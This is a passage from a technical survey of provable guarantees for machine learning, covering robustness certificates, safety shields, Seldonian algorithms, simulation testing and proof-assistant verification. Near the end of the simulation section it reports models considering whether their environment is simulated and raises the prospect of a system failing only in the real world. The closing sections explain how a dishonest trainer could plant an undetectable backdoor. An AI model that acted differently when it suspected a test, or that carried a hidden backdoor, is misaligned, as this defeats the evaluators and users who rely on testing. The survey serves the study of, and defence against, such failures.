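The proof uses only the properties of the noise. Among all sets of noisy inputs that have probability p around x, the one whose probability falls fastest when x moves by a distance r is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. Its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as r < R. The inputs that f assigns to the winning class have probability at least p around x, so their probability also stays above 1/2 for r < R, however f was produced.

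In practice p is unknown, so the system estimates a lower limit on it by sampling. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a typical setup for CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.25, 10,000 noisy copies of each image and a 0.1% chance that the estimate is too high. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p is only 0.9993, so the radius can't exceed about 0.80. If the lower limit is below 1/2, the classifier abstains.

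The theorem covers the smoothed system, so anyone who deploys f alone loses the guarantee. Training still matters because an ordinary classifier may do badly on noisy images, so developers usually train f with the same noise. The method works better for limits on Euclidean distance than for limits on how much each pixel can change. When Mao and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, a recent smoothing method certified at most 14.57% of images, while MTL-IBP certified 35.41%.

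### Safety while the system is still learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards. A robot or car that learns this way could cause an accident before training ends, so a proof about the finished policy would come too late to prevent it. A shield is a program that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces unsafe ones with a fallback.

Suppose a car is approaching a wall, with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s every second. From speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop, so a state is safe if at least that much road remains. At 20 m/s and 50 metres from the wall, the car is safe because it needs 40 metres. If the agent proposes holding that speed for one second, the shield brakes instead, because holding it would leave the car 30 metres from the wall and still needing 40. After one second of braking, the car is still safe, since it has 32.5 metres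 left and needs 22.5.

The safety proof is by induction. The car starts in a safe state. At each step, the shield either allows an action that leads to another safe state or brakes, which also keeps the state safe. The car therefore never hits the wall, whatever the network's weights and however randomly it explores.

Fulton and Platzer developed this approach in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), using a theorem prover for systems that combine a controller's decisions with continuous motion. The proof assumes a correct model of the environment. On a wet road where braking slows the car above by only 3 m/s every second, it would need 67 metres to stop and would hit the wall. Their system therefore also monitors whether the world behaves as the model predicts. If it doesn't, the agent may try actions outside the verified set, but the proof no longer covers the agent's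 behaviour.

A fixed shield can be so cautious that it prevents the agent from learning a good policy. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), Anderson, Verma and colleagues update the shield during training. The shield is a simple program that imitates the learned policy. Their method verifies each new version of this program and never needs to verify the neural network, which would be much harder.

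All these built-in guarantees require someone to write the property as a formula simple enough for a layer or a shield to enforce. This works for a dose limit or a stopping distance, but not for "recognize every pedestrian", because nobody can write down which images contain one, which is why engineers train a network for the task. Some systems need both kinds of property. For example, if the car measures its distance from obstacles with a camera and a neural network, the shield's proof assumes that the network's measurements are correct.

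## Statistical tests of a learner's output and of the procedure itself

Even for a property like recognizing pedestrians, people can label a sample of images and count how often a model misses a pedestrian. A program can train a model by any method, test it on examples not used in training, and return "no solution found" if the model does too badly. Whatever happens during training, this program will rarely return a bad model. The test checks only one finished model, but it is a step in the procedure, so its statistical guarantee is a theorem about the procedure.

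### Train, test and reject

Suppose a model's error rate must be at most 5%, and the program has 1,000 labelled examples to test it on. Hoeffding's inequality again gives a margin of 3.9 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the program returns the model only if the model makes at most 11 mistakes, a measured error rate of 1.1%.

A model with a true error rate above 5% can pass only if its error rate on the test sample is more than 3.9 points below its true rate. For any particular model, this happens with at most 5% of test samples. The test examples are independent of the training run, so this limit applies to whichever model the run produces, and therefore to the procedure as a whole. The proof assumes nothing about training except that the trainer can't see or influence the test examples, so it covers non-convex losses, buggy code and even a dishonest trainer. The number of weights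 doesn't matter either, because only one model is tested.

The guarantee limits the share of all runs that return a bad model, not the share of returned models that are bad. If training always produces bad models, at most 5% of runs return a model, but every returned model is bad. Someone who knows only that a model passed the test therefore can't conclude that it is good with 95% probability.

### Seldonian algorithms

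Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built a general framework on this idea. They named it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user chooses a function g that measures undesirable behaviour, where g(θ) ≤ 0 means that model θ is acceptable, and a failure probability δ. A learner A is Seldonian if

Pr(g(A(S)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

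where S is all the data the learner receives, including the test data. If one drew many datasets and ran the learner on each, at most about a fraction δ of the runs would return an unacceptable model. "No solution found" counts as acceptable. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an early version of this work, traces the approach to learning algorithms for digital marketing that had only one constraint, which was that performance should improve.

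The framework's regression algorithm has four steps:

1. It splits the data at random, with 20% for training and 80% for the test.
2. Using the first part, it looks for the most accurate model that it expects to pass the test. One version doubles the expected margin of error, so that fewer candidates narrowly fail.
3. Using the second part, it computes an upper confidence bound on g for this one candidate.
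4. It returns the candidate if the bound is at most zero, and "no solution found" otherwise.

The user only has to provide a measurement whose average over the data equals g, and doesn't need to know the value of g for any model. For example, the user can score each harmful outcome 1 and each harmless one 0, then subtract the rate of harm they will tolerate from each score.

Hoeffding's inequality makes step 3 valid for any distribution with a bounded range, but its bounds are loose. Student's t-test gives tighter bounds by assuming that the measurements' average follows a normal distribution, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call learners that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. In a synthetic hiring task, the Hoeffding version needed about 300,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time, while the t-test version needed about 10,000.

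Thomas and colleagues applied the t-test version to the records of 43,303 students in Brazil, using nine entrance exam scores to predict average grades on a scale from 0 to 4. They required the average prediction errors for men and women to differ by at most 0.05, with δ = 5%. Three standard methods underestimated women's grades relative to men's by 0.27 or 0.28 points. The quasi-Seldonian versions kept the difference between 0.01 and 0.03 and always returned a model, with slightly larger errors overall. Ordinary regression with a penalty for unfairness gave a difference of 0.04 or 0.26, depending on the penalty's weight, and the right weight is hard to know in advance.

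A second experiment adjusted insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The new dosing policy was not allowed to make low blood sugar more common than it was under the initial policy. Over 200 trials, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that broke this rule, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A similar algorithm that did not enforce the rule often returned policies that broke it, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar.

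### High-confidence constraints for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the framework to chatbots in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Chittepu and colleagues trained two scoring models on such judgements, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. Their constraint is that the average cost of the chatbot's responses to random prompts must not exceed a threshold τ.

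The method first trains the chatbot to earn a high reward while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the cost below τ. It then scores the chatbot's responses to held-out prompts and applies a t-test. The proof is the one given above, and it relies on the t-test's assumption of normality. Chittepu and colleagues note that Hoeffding's inequality would remove the need for this assumption if the costs were bounded.

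They ran the procedure 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion weights, with δ = 10%, and it never returned a model that broke the constraint. If the runs were independent, this would rule out a failure rate above 9.5% with 95% confidence, just below the theorem's 10% limit. But the training sets were resamples of the same data. Every candidate also passed the test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject a bad model.

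In another experiment, they compared their method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method with a similar constraint but no final test. They ran each method once at each of five thresholds, using a 3-billion-parameter model. Both methods met the three loosest thresholds, but only theirs met the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts and judged theirs less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%, with the rest tied.

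The theorem limits the average score from the cost model, which is a weak substitute for safety. A chatbot whose responses cost −1 on 99 prompts and +50 on the hundredth has an average cost of −0.49, so it would satisfy a threshold of 0. The threshold is also hard to interpret. The cost model learns only from differences between two responses to the same prompt, so its scores would fit the human judgements equally well if they were all 10 higher. A cost below 0 therefore doesn't by itself mean a response is harmless.

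*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) shows that average harm can fall while the most harmful responses get worse. For a model with 4 billion weights, initial safety training lowered the average harm score from 0.43 to 0.35, but the score for the most harmful responses rose from 0.71 to 0.74.

A Seldonian constraint can limit rare harms directly. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, a tumour classifier must have at most a 0.1% probability of calling a malignant tumour benign. Establishing this with 95% confidence takes at least 2,995 malignant test cases with no misses. For a chatbot, someone also has to decide reliably whether each response is harmful.

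### Refusals, retries and changing data

A learner that always returns "no solution found" satisfies every Seldonian constraint, so the guarantee is useful only if the learner usually returns a solution. Returning no solution is harmless when there is an acceptable fallback, such as the insulin policy a doctor has already chosen. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the framework may not work where someone has to make a new decision.

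*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) filters an existing model's outputs instead of rejecting the whole model. It uses rejection sampling, which draws possible outputs and discards some of them. This can make it possible to use a model that a Seldonian test would reject, but it controls the expected risk instead of giving a high-probability guarantee.

The other method checks every output while the system is in use and replaces any that breaks a stated rule. *Generalization Analysis on Learning with a Concurrent Verifier* (Nishino, Nakamura and Yasuda, 2022) analyses this method. Like a shield, it guarantees that every output follows the rule, but a program must be able to check the rule. If some model in the class makes no errors and training comes close to it, then correcting the trained model's outputs gives nearly the lowest error possible under the rule. Otherwise, training may pick the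 wrong model to correct. Suppose model A makes errors on 10% of inputs without ever breaking the rule, while model B makes errors on 12%, all of which the verifier can detect and fix. Training picks A because it makes fewer errors, although B would make no errors after correction.

A developer whose model fails may train another and test again. If every model is bad and each has a 5% chance of passing on fresh test data, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. Dividing δ among the attempts keeps the overall chance of passing a bad model at or below δ, by the union bound. The insulin algorithm divides δ this way because it tests several policies on the same data. With 20 attempts and a total δ of 5%, each attempt gets 0.25%, and keeping Hoeffding's margin at 3.9 points then takes 2,000 test examples instead of 1,000.

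This correction works if the developer learns only that a model failed. Each new candidate then depends on the training data and the number of failures so far, so the list of possible candidates is fixed before the test. If the developer looks at which test examples the model got wrong and trains the next model to handle them, the next test needs new data for the guarantee to hold.

Even one properly run test applies only to data like the data it used. Chittepu and colleagues assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in training, and they warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. Suppose a test shows that at most 1% of responses are harmful. If 10% of the prompts in deployment are of a kind that the test didn't include, up to 10.9% of responses could be harmful, because the model could respond harmfully to all of the new prompts and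 to 1% of the rest.

### Testing the process in many simulated worlds

Kalai proposes testing the training process itself in many simulated environments, each with its own data and failure test. Each run goes from the first training step to the use of the finished model among simulated people or other actors. The failure test can check for anything its author can program, including unfair treatment or an AI taking control. It could also compare how the simulated world turns out with and without the AI.

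If each run fails with probability p, the chance that none of n independent runs fails is (1−p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this first falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 runs without a failure rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

| Failure rate ruled out | Runs needed for 95% confidence | Runs needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 44 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 4,603 |

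These numbers apply only if no run fails. If testers decide in advance to tolerate one failure, they need 473 runs to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. If developers change the process after a failure, the count starts again with new environments, and the union bound also applies to these repeated attempts.

Testing the process has an advantage when harm is hard to recognize in a model's output. In slides included in Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), *Human-AI Alignment*, Kalai gives the example of code that looks safe but hides a security vulnerability, and argues that even a superintelligent reviewer would miss some such flaws. In a simulation, testers can let events run until an attacker exploits the flaw and then record the damage, which they can't safely do in the real world.

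The main difficulty is still whether the real world is a plausible draw from the simulated distribution. Suppose only one simulated environment in 1,000 resembles the real world in some important way, and the process fails in all of those environments but in no others. Then 299 runs would miss the problem 74% of the time. Passing would correctly show that the process seldom fails across the distribution, but the process would still fail in the real world. Kalai argues that a broad range of simulations is better than a single detailed copy of the real world, which gives no guarantee if it is wrong.

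Models may also behave differently if they suspect they are in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes tests in which most models considered, in a majority of samples, whether the internet services they were using were simulated. This may matter less in Kalai's scheme, where a model also learns from data produced inside the simulated world and so has less to compare that world with. But a system that could recognize the real world might fail only there. A later section examines this possibility.

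The other obstacle is the computing power required. Training VaultGemma, which has only 1 billion weights, took 2,048 chips. Doing 299 such runs at once would take more than 600,000 chips, not counting the simulations or the work of creating 299 sets of training data. Testers could train smaller models instead, but model size is a setting of the training procedure, so the guarantee would apply only to the smaller models.

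### The theory behind the proposal

Kalai said his idea was loosely based on a 2021 paper from his time at Microsoft Research, which he didn't name. It was probably *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (Garg, Kalai and colleagues). That paper assumes a distribution over domains, such as US states, each with its own distribution of examples, such as photographs of road signs. The learner receives a dataset from each of several randomly chosen domains and has to produce a classifier that does well on examples from new domains.

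Garg and colleagues point out that ordinary PAC theory gives a guarantee here if the learner uses just one example from each domain, because those examples are independent draws from the combined distribution over domains and examples. For the blood test, 29 patients from 29 randomly chosen hospitals would be enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 10% on patients from new hospitals, provided that the same threshold applies everywhere. If all 29 patients came from one hospital, the guarantee would cover only that hospital.

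The rest of the paper shows how further examples from each domain can help. In one experiment, the task was to sort university web pages into categories such as faculty, student and course pages. The method removed words that were good predictors at some universities but not at others, which improved accuracy at universities outside the training data.

Kalai's proposal keeps the distribution over domains but tests the training procedure instead of a single trained model. Garg and colleagues train one classifier on data from many domains and use it in new ones. Kalai would train a separate model in each environment, keeping only the training code the same. The 299-run calculation therefore needs only independent environments and a reliable test for failure, not the paper's theorems about learning. In April 2025, Kalai said he had not written a paper on the proposal. His slides from that December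 list simulation as one possible tool for overseeing future AI but do not develop the idea.

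## Learners verified in proof assistants

A proof about a learner can contain a mistake, or the program that runs can differ from the algorithm in the proof, as happened with several versions of DP-SGD. Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle can rule out mistakes in the proof. They can also check that the proof holds for the program itself, if someone writes both in the same language. So far, researchers have verified simple learners and parts of neural network training this way.

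### What a proof assistant checks

In Lean and Rocq, a statement is a type and a proof is a value of that type. Checking a proof therefore resembles type checking in a compiler, which rejects a program that divides a number by a name. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) gives the example of a division function whose third argument is a proof that the divisor is not zero. A call without such a proof doesn't compile. Lean deletes the proofs during compilation, so they don't slow the program down.

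A small program called the kernel checks every finished proof. A reader has to trust the kernel and the axioms, but not the person or software that found the proof. Authors can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry", or add an axiom of their own. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so a reader can detect either shortcut.

Researchers may use a proof assistant to verify a theorem of learning theory that mentions no particular program, a learning algorithm written as a mathematical function, or the code that trains the model. The closer the subject is to running code, the more there is to prove or trust, such as rounding, compilers and hardware.

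### The blood test in Lean

Tassarotti and colleagues verified the blood-test learner as a mathematical function. Their Lean definition replaces the level of every healthy patient with 0, then returns the largest value. The PAC argument uses two facts about this result that are trivial to prove, and almost all the work goes into reasoning about the probabilities.

The argument from the first section uses a range of levels just below the true threshold t that contains a fraction ε of the population. Textbooks define the lower end θ of this range so that it contains exactly ε, but such a θ may not exist. Suppose half the population has a level of 3, the other half has a level of 10, t is 5, and ε is 25%. The range from θ to 5 contains half the population if θ is at most 3, and nobody if θ is higher.

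Tassarotti and colleagues instead take the largest θ for which the levels from θ to t inclusive have total probability at least ε, and prove that the levels strictly above θ, up to t, have total probability at most ε. The first inequality limits the chance that every training patient misses the slice from θ to t. Once one patient lands in it, the rule can be wrong only about people strictly above θ, so the second inequality limits its error rate to ε. In the example θ is 3, and a single training patient with that level gives a cut-off that makes no mistakes.

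Two standard textbooks contain the flawed step. A third defines θ correctly but calls its properties "not hard to see", though proving them was the hardest part of the formalization. The flaw did little harm because the third book's errata had already pointed it out and all three books later derive the result correctly from general theorems.

The article that describes the Lean proof has a small error of its own. According to its text, it is enough to have

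n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−ε) − 1

examples, which means 28 for ε = 10% and δ = 5%. But 28 patients can all miss a slice of exactly 10% with probability 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%, which is slightly too high. The Lean theorem itself is correct, because in the code a list of "length" n holds n + 1 examples, so it requires 29 patients. The kernel had checked the formal statement, but it could not check the English sentence describing it.

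This learner can't run exactly as written because it compares exact real numbers, which no program can do in every case. A hospital would need a version that works with rounded measurements, and the proof doesn't cover such a version.

### Training as an unknown function

The stump proof uses facts about what the learner returns. *Certifying the True Error* (Bagnall and Stewart, 2019) presents MLCert, a system that can work without such facts. Its Rocq proof establishes the finite-class bound described earlier. In the theorem for neural networks, training is an "oracle", an unknown function that takes the training set and returns weights. The theorem therefore applies to networks trained in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, without any proof about TensorFlow.

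Bagnall and Stewart trained two networks, each with ten hidden units, to recognize handwritten digits from the EMNIST dataset. They trained on 240,000 images and held out another 40,000. The table gives the accuracy that the theorems guarantee, with a one-in-a-billion chance that the guarantee fails.

| Size of each weight | Bits to describe the network | Accuracy on training data | Guaranteed from training data | Guaranteed from held-out data |
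|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 15,944 | 92.5% | 77% | 91% |
| 16 bits | 127,104 | 95.8% | 53% | 94% |

The larger weights make the network more accurate, but they raise the margin for the training-data bound from 15 to 43 percentage points. The margin for the held-out bound doesn't depend on the size of the weights and is 1.6 points in both cases.

Anyone could calculate these percentages from the formula, but working in a proof assistant lets a larger proof use the result. Bagnall and Stewart give the example of a car whose brakes depend on a neural network, where a bound on the network's error could become one step in a proof that the car will probably stop in time.

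The 77% figure still depends on unverified software. A Python script copies the trained weights into Rocq, and other unverified code feeds images to the network and counts the correct answers. MLCert also takes two textbook inequalities about probability distributions as axioms, and the theorem assumes independent examples.

### Conditions that textbooks leave out

MLCert's class of networks is finite because each weight has a fixed number of bits. Most learning theory allows real-valued weights, which raises a problem that proofs on paper usually skip. Probability theory can't consistently assign a probability to every set of real numbers, only to measurable sets. These include the Borel sets, built from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. The event "some model in the class has a large generalization gap" is a union of uncountably many events, one for each model,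 so it may have no probability even if each of those events does.

Sonoda and colleagues use continuity to avoid this problem in their Lean proof of the Rademacher bound. Every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. If each model's loss changes continuously with its weights, the least upper bound of the gap over all real weights therefore equals the one over rational weights, which is measurable because there are only countably many rational numbers. The proof also needs conditions that keep the average loss continuous. Authors routinely rely on these requirements without stating them, and Sonoda and colleagues present the explicit list as their new mathematical contribution.

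Their bounds still depend on the worst model in the whole class. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) formalizes a sharper method that uses only the models close to the best one. It measures the size of this smaller class by the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover it, and combines the counts for all radii. For least-squares regression, the method gives the best possible error rates. The formalization took about 30,000 lines of Lean, including results on Gaussian distributions that no proof assistant had contained before.

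The same measurability problem affects the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, which links PAC learnability to finite VC dimension. The proof needs the probability that some hypothesis makes noticeably more errors on a second, imaginary sample than on the training sample. Krapp and Wirth assumed conditions under which this event is a Borel set. In *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, Gupta (2026) proves that a weaker condition is enough, namely that the event differs from a Borel set by at most a set of probability zero. Gupta also gives a hypothesis class that meets only the weaker condition, and formalizes the main results in Lean.

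Gupta's condition holds whenever the predictions are a Borel function of the parameters and the input. That includes ordinary neural networks with real-valued weights, since their outputs depend continuously on both. Practical models therefore avoid this problem, but the theorem does need some condition. In *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One*, Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues (2026) construct a class of VC dimension one, the smallest interesting value, and a learner that always fits its training data but is not PAC. Their construction uses only the standard axioms of set theory, whereas earlier examples needed extra assumptions such as the continuum hypothesis.

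The class is a chain of sets of numbers between 0 and 1, each containing the earlier ones. A chain can't label two points in all four ways, so the VC dimension is 1. Every set in the chain except the whole interval has probability zero, but any measurable set that contains all of these smaller sets has probability one.

Given some positive examples, the learner returns the first small set that contains them all, or the whole interval if no small set does. Suppose the correct answer is the whole interval, so every example is positive. If all the examples lie in the small sets, the learner returns one of those sets. That set fits the sample perfectly but is wrong about new numbers with probability one. More data doesn't help, because for every sample size, any measurable event that includes all these bad samples has probability one. Campos and colleagues note that some other learner might still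 be PAC for the same class.

### A perceptron that provably stops

One of the simplest verified learners that runs as code is the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt invented in 1957. It looks for a vector of weights w such that w·x is positive for examples x with label l = 1 and negative for those with l = −1. Starting from w = 0, it goes through the examples repeatedly and adds l·x to w whenever it gets one wrong. *Verified Perceptron Convergence Theorem*, by Murphy, Gray and Stewart, implements the perceptron in Rocq and proves that it stops whenever some vector u separates the two classes.

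The proof bounds the length of w above and below. Let a be the smallest value of u·(l·x) over the training examples, and let M be the largest squared length of any example.

Each correction raises u·w by at least a, so after k corrections u·w is at least ak. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖w‖² is then at least a²k²/‖u‖². The perceptron corrects w only when w·(l·x) is zero or negative, so each correction raises ‖w‖² by at most M, and after k corrections ‖w‖² is at most Mk. Together these give

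a²k²/‖u‖² ≤ Mk, and therefore k ≤ M‖u‖²/a².

If u and the longest example have length 1 and a is 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 corrections. Every pass through the data except the last includes at least one correction, so the program finishes within 101 passes.

This guarantee covers every separable dataset and every order of the examples. The program uses exact fractions, so rounding can't invalidate the proof, and the proof adds no axioms. But the guarantee is only that the final weights classify the training data correctly, and computing the bound on the number of corrections requires knowing a separating vector u. If no such vector exists, the program keeps correcting the weights until it reaches a preset limit on the number of passes.

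Murphy and colleagues ran the program by automatically translating it from Rocq into Haskell. With careful tuning, it was about as fast as a C++ version that also used exact fractions. They also tried a design that needed less computation, in which an unverified C++ program finds the weights using ordinary rounded arithmetic and a verified Rocq program checks that they separate the data. A bug in the C++ program could then prevent it from finding weights, but wrong weights would not pass the check. Unlike the convergence theorem, this check covers only one finished set of weights.

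### Gradients and rounding

Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes the gradients used to train neural networks. Certigrad, which Selsam, Liang and Dill built in Lean in 2017, was an early attempt to verify it. They proved that the program's randomly sampled gradients are correct on average. Tassarotti and colleagues report that the proof assumes various basic mathematical facts as axioms, any of which could be wrong. Selsam and colleagues argued that the work still removes mistakes from the rest of the algorithm.

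TorchLean, the newer Lean framework by George and colleagues, represents a network and its loss as a graph of simple operations. Backpropagation first computes every intermediate value, then goes through the graph in reverse. In the one-weight model from the first section, the weight is θ = 1, the input is 2 and the correct output is 6. The prediction is p = 2, the error is e = p − 6 = −4 and the loss is e² = 16. In reverse, the loss changes at a rate of 2e = −8 with respect to e, and at the same rate with respect to p. Since p = 2θ, the rate with respect to θ is −16, the gradient given earlier. If several later operations use the same value, the rate for that value is the sum of their contributions.

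The main theorem states that this procedure gives the exact derivative for any graph whose individual operations have correct derivative rules. A developer who adds an operation only has to prove that operation's rule correct. ReLU has no derivative at 0, so graphs that contain it need a separate version of the theorem with extra conditions. A correct gradient ensures that each step follows the formula, but it doesn't determine where training ends up or how well the model works.

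The theorem is about exact real numbers, but training software rounds its results. For example, standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic has no number between 1 and about 1.00000012. Adding 0.00000001 to a weight of 1 therefore leaves the weight unchanged, although the theorem's formula would increase it.

*FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) provides verified rounded arithmetic for Lean. It proves that each of its software routines returns exactly the specified result for every input, including infinities and invalid values. The specification must state when rounding happens, because this can change the result. For example, with 16 significant bits, the product in (1 + 2⁻⁹)(1 − 2⁻⁹) − 1 rounds to 1, so subtracting 1 gives 0. A single operation that rounds only at the end gives the correct answer, −2⁻¹⁸. FloatLib treats the two methods as different operations, and its theorems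 bound the rounding error of each.

These proofs don't extend to the processor's own arithmetic instructions. Doing the arithmetic in software avoids relying on those instructions but can be far too slow for training. In one TorchLean experiment, refining a small neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long.

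TorchLean can also use a graphics processor through CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, but the proof does not cover the CUDA routines. Some of them add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, which changes the rounding. George and colleagues state as an assumption that each routine matches its Lean definition, which they can test but have not proved.

### A learner whose answer is exactly right

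Mascherbauer and Aichernig verified a complete learner, Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, which can learn a finite automaton exactly rather than approximately. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a word one letter at a time and accepts or rejects it depending on the state it ends in. Engineers use learners like L* to work out how existing software behaves, and have found security flaws in implementations of the internet encryption protocol TLS this way.

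The learner may ask a "teacher" two kinds of question: whether a given word should be accepted, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher should return a counterexample, a word that the automaton misclassifies.

Suppose the correct automaton accepts words of a's and b's that contain an even number of each. The learner finds that the empty word is accepted while "a" and "b" are not, and proposes a two-state automaton. This automaton wrongly rejects "bb", which the teacher returns as a counterexample. The learner then looks for endings that distinguish words it had treated alike. For example, "a" and "b" are both rejected, but adding an "a" to each gives "aa", which is accepted, and "ba", which is not, so "a" and "b" need separate states. After one more counterexample, "bab", the learner has the four states it needs.

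Every counterexample leads to at least one new state. The learner separates two words only when some ending distinguishes them, and any correct automaton must also separate them. The learner's automaton therefore can't have more states than the smallest correct one, so the process must stop.

The Lean proof covers the code that runs. If some finite automaton is correct and every counterexample from the teacher is genuine, the program stops, and its result has no more states than the smallest correct automaton. If the teacher also never approves a wrong automaton, the result is correct.

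The teacher supplied with the program doesn't meet that last condition. In the example, it tests each proposed automaton on 500 random ten-letter words, so a wrong one could pass. If the words are chosen independently of the proposal, passing all 500 tests shows with 95% confidence that the automaton is wrong on at most 0.6% of such words. This is the kind of statistical guarantee described in the previous section, not exact correctness. In the example, Mascherbauer and Aichernig could still prove the learned automaton correct afterwards, because it has four states and they already knew a correct automaton of that size.

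A perfect teacher is possible in principle when the correct automaton is known, but then there is little left to learn. For a task such as recognizing pedestrians, nobody can build a teacher that reliably confirms a correct model, so a theorem of this form would not apply there.

### What each proof leaves to trust

All the projects in the table rely on the kernel of their proof assistant. The last column lists what else a user has to trust.

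| Work | What the proof establishes | Trusted without proof |
|---|---|---|
| Tassarotti and colleagues, decision stumps | A PAC guarantee for any distribution of levels | That a usable program matches a function on exact real numbers |
| Bagnall and Stewart, MLCert | A limit on the generalization gap for any training program | Two inequalities, the import script, and the code that measures accuracy |
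| Murphy and colleagues, perceptron | Training stops with correct weights on any separable dataset | The translation into Haskell and the Haskell compiler |
| Selsam and colleagues, Certigrad | Sampled gradients are correct on average | Mathematical facts added as axioms, and an outside numerical library |
| George and colleagues, TorchLean | Backpropagation gives exact derivatives over real numbers | GPU routines, and the match between real and rounded arithmetic on hardware |
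| George and colleagues, FloatLib | Software arithmetic returns the specified result | Lean's compiler and runtime |
| Mascherbauer and Aichernig, L* | Training stops, and the result is exact with a perfect teacher | Lean's compiler and runtime, and the teacher's approval |

The machine-checked privacy proofs described earlier, SampCert and Sato's, have similar limits.

### Proofs written by AI

Verification has been rare in machine learning partly because the proofs take so much labour to write, but AI systems now do much of the writing. Zhang and colleagues planned each proof and broke it into small lemmas, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote the Lean code. The 30,000 lines took about 500 hours of supervised work and contain no gaps or added axioms.

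Mascherbauer and Aichernig wrote the core of the verification themselves because the first AI models they tried made up lemmas and left gaps in proofs. For a later revision, they used Claude Code with a newer model to add the final theorems on correctness, minimality and uniqueness, and to prove the properties of the random-word teacher.

The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it. This makes AI-written proofs easier to trust than AI-written arguments in English, which someone has to read line by line. Campos and colleagues used a language model to write first drafts of their proofs, then reviewed and revised all of its output by hand.

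People still have to check that each theorem establishes the property they need. One of the L* theorems states that any correct automaton with no more states than the learner's result must have the same structure as that result. This holds even if the result is wrong, because a wrong result always has fewer states than every correct automaton, so no automaton meets the theorem's condition. Mascherbauer and Aichernig point this out, but someone who read only a list of proved theorems could mistake this one for a guarantee that the result is correct.

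Making proofs easier to produce should help most where the specification is clear and the proof takes a lot of work, as with GPU routines and the scripts that copy weights from one program to another. It can't make a loose theorem tighter. If AI verified every remaining piece of software in MLCert, the training-data guarantee for the 16-bit network would still be 53%, although the network's measured accuracy is about 96%.

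## Showing that a model came from the stated training run

A theorem about a training procedure applies only to models that the procedure produced. Suppose a hospital buys a model with a proof that DP-SGD protects the patients in its training data. The proof is no help if the vendor ran different code, added undeclared records or delivered another model. The hospital also needs evidence that the weights it received came from the stated run, and testing the model can't always provide it.

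### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can leave a backdoor that no efficient test of the model will find. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key can change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on held-out applications, but the company could still sell applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval.

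The result holds for every kind of model when the tester can only query it. For testers who also have the weights and training data, Goldwasser and colleagues proved the result for two simple kinds of learner and did not settle whether it holds for other training methods. The result is consistent with the robustness certificates described earlier, which also rule out backdoors triggered by changes smaller than the certified radius.

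Evidence that a model came from an honest run of the agreed code on the agreed data removes the need to search for a backdoor, since such a run doesn't plant one. The evidence must also cover the random seed, because in the results for testers with full access, the trainer tampered only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies: the verifier supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that they were properly drawn, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly.

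### Why repeating a run gives different weights

The obvious check is to repeat the whole training run and compare the resulting models. This takes as much computation as the original run, and the models usually don't match even if the developer reported the run truthfully. Computers round after each floating-point operation, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among many threads, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary from run to run.

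*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the weights of a small image classifier differ when training is repeated with the same initial weights and batches. Repeating a single step gave almost identical weights. Repeating all 200 passes through the data gave final weights that differed from the original ones by about 95% of the distance between two independently trained networks. Software settings that remove some of the randomness lowered this to 57%, but they slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. A verifier can therefore check short segments of a run by repeating them and allowing some tolerance, but can't check a whole run by repeating it from start to finish.

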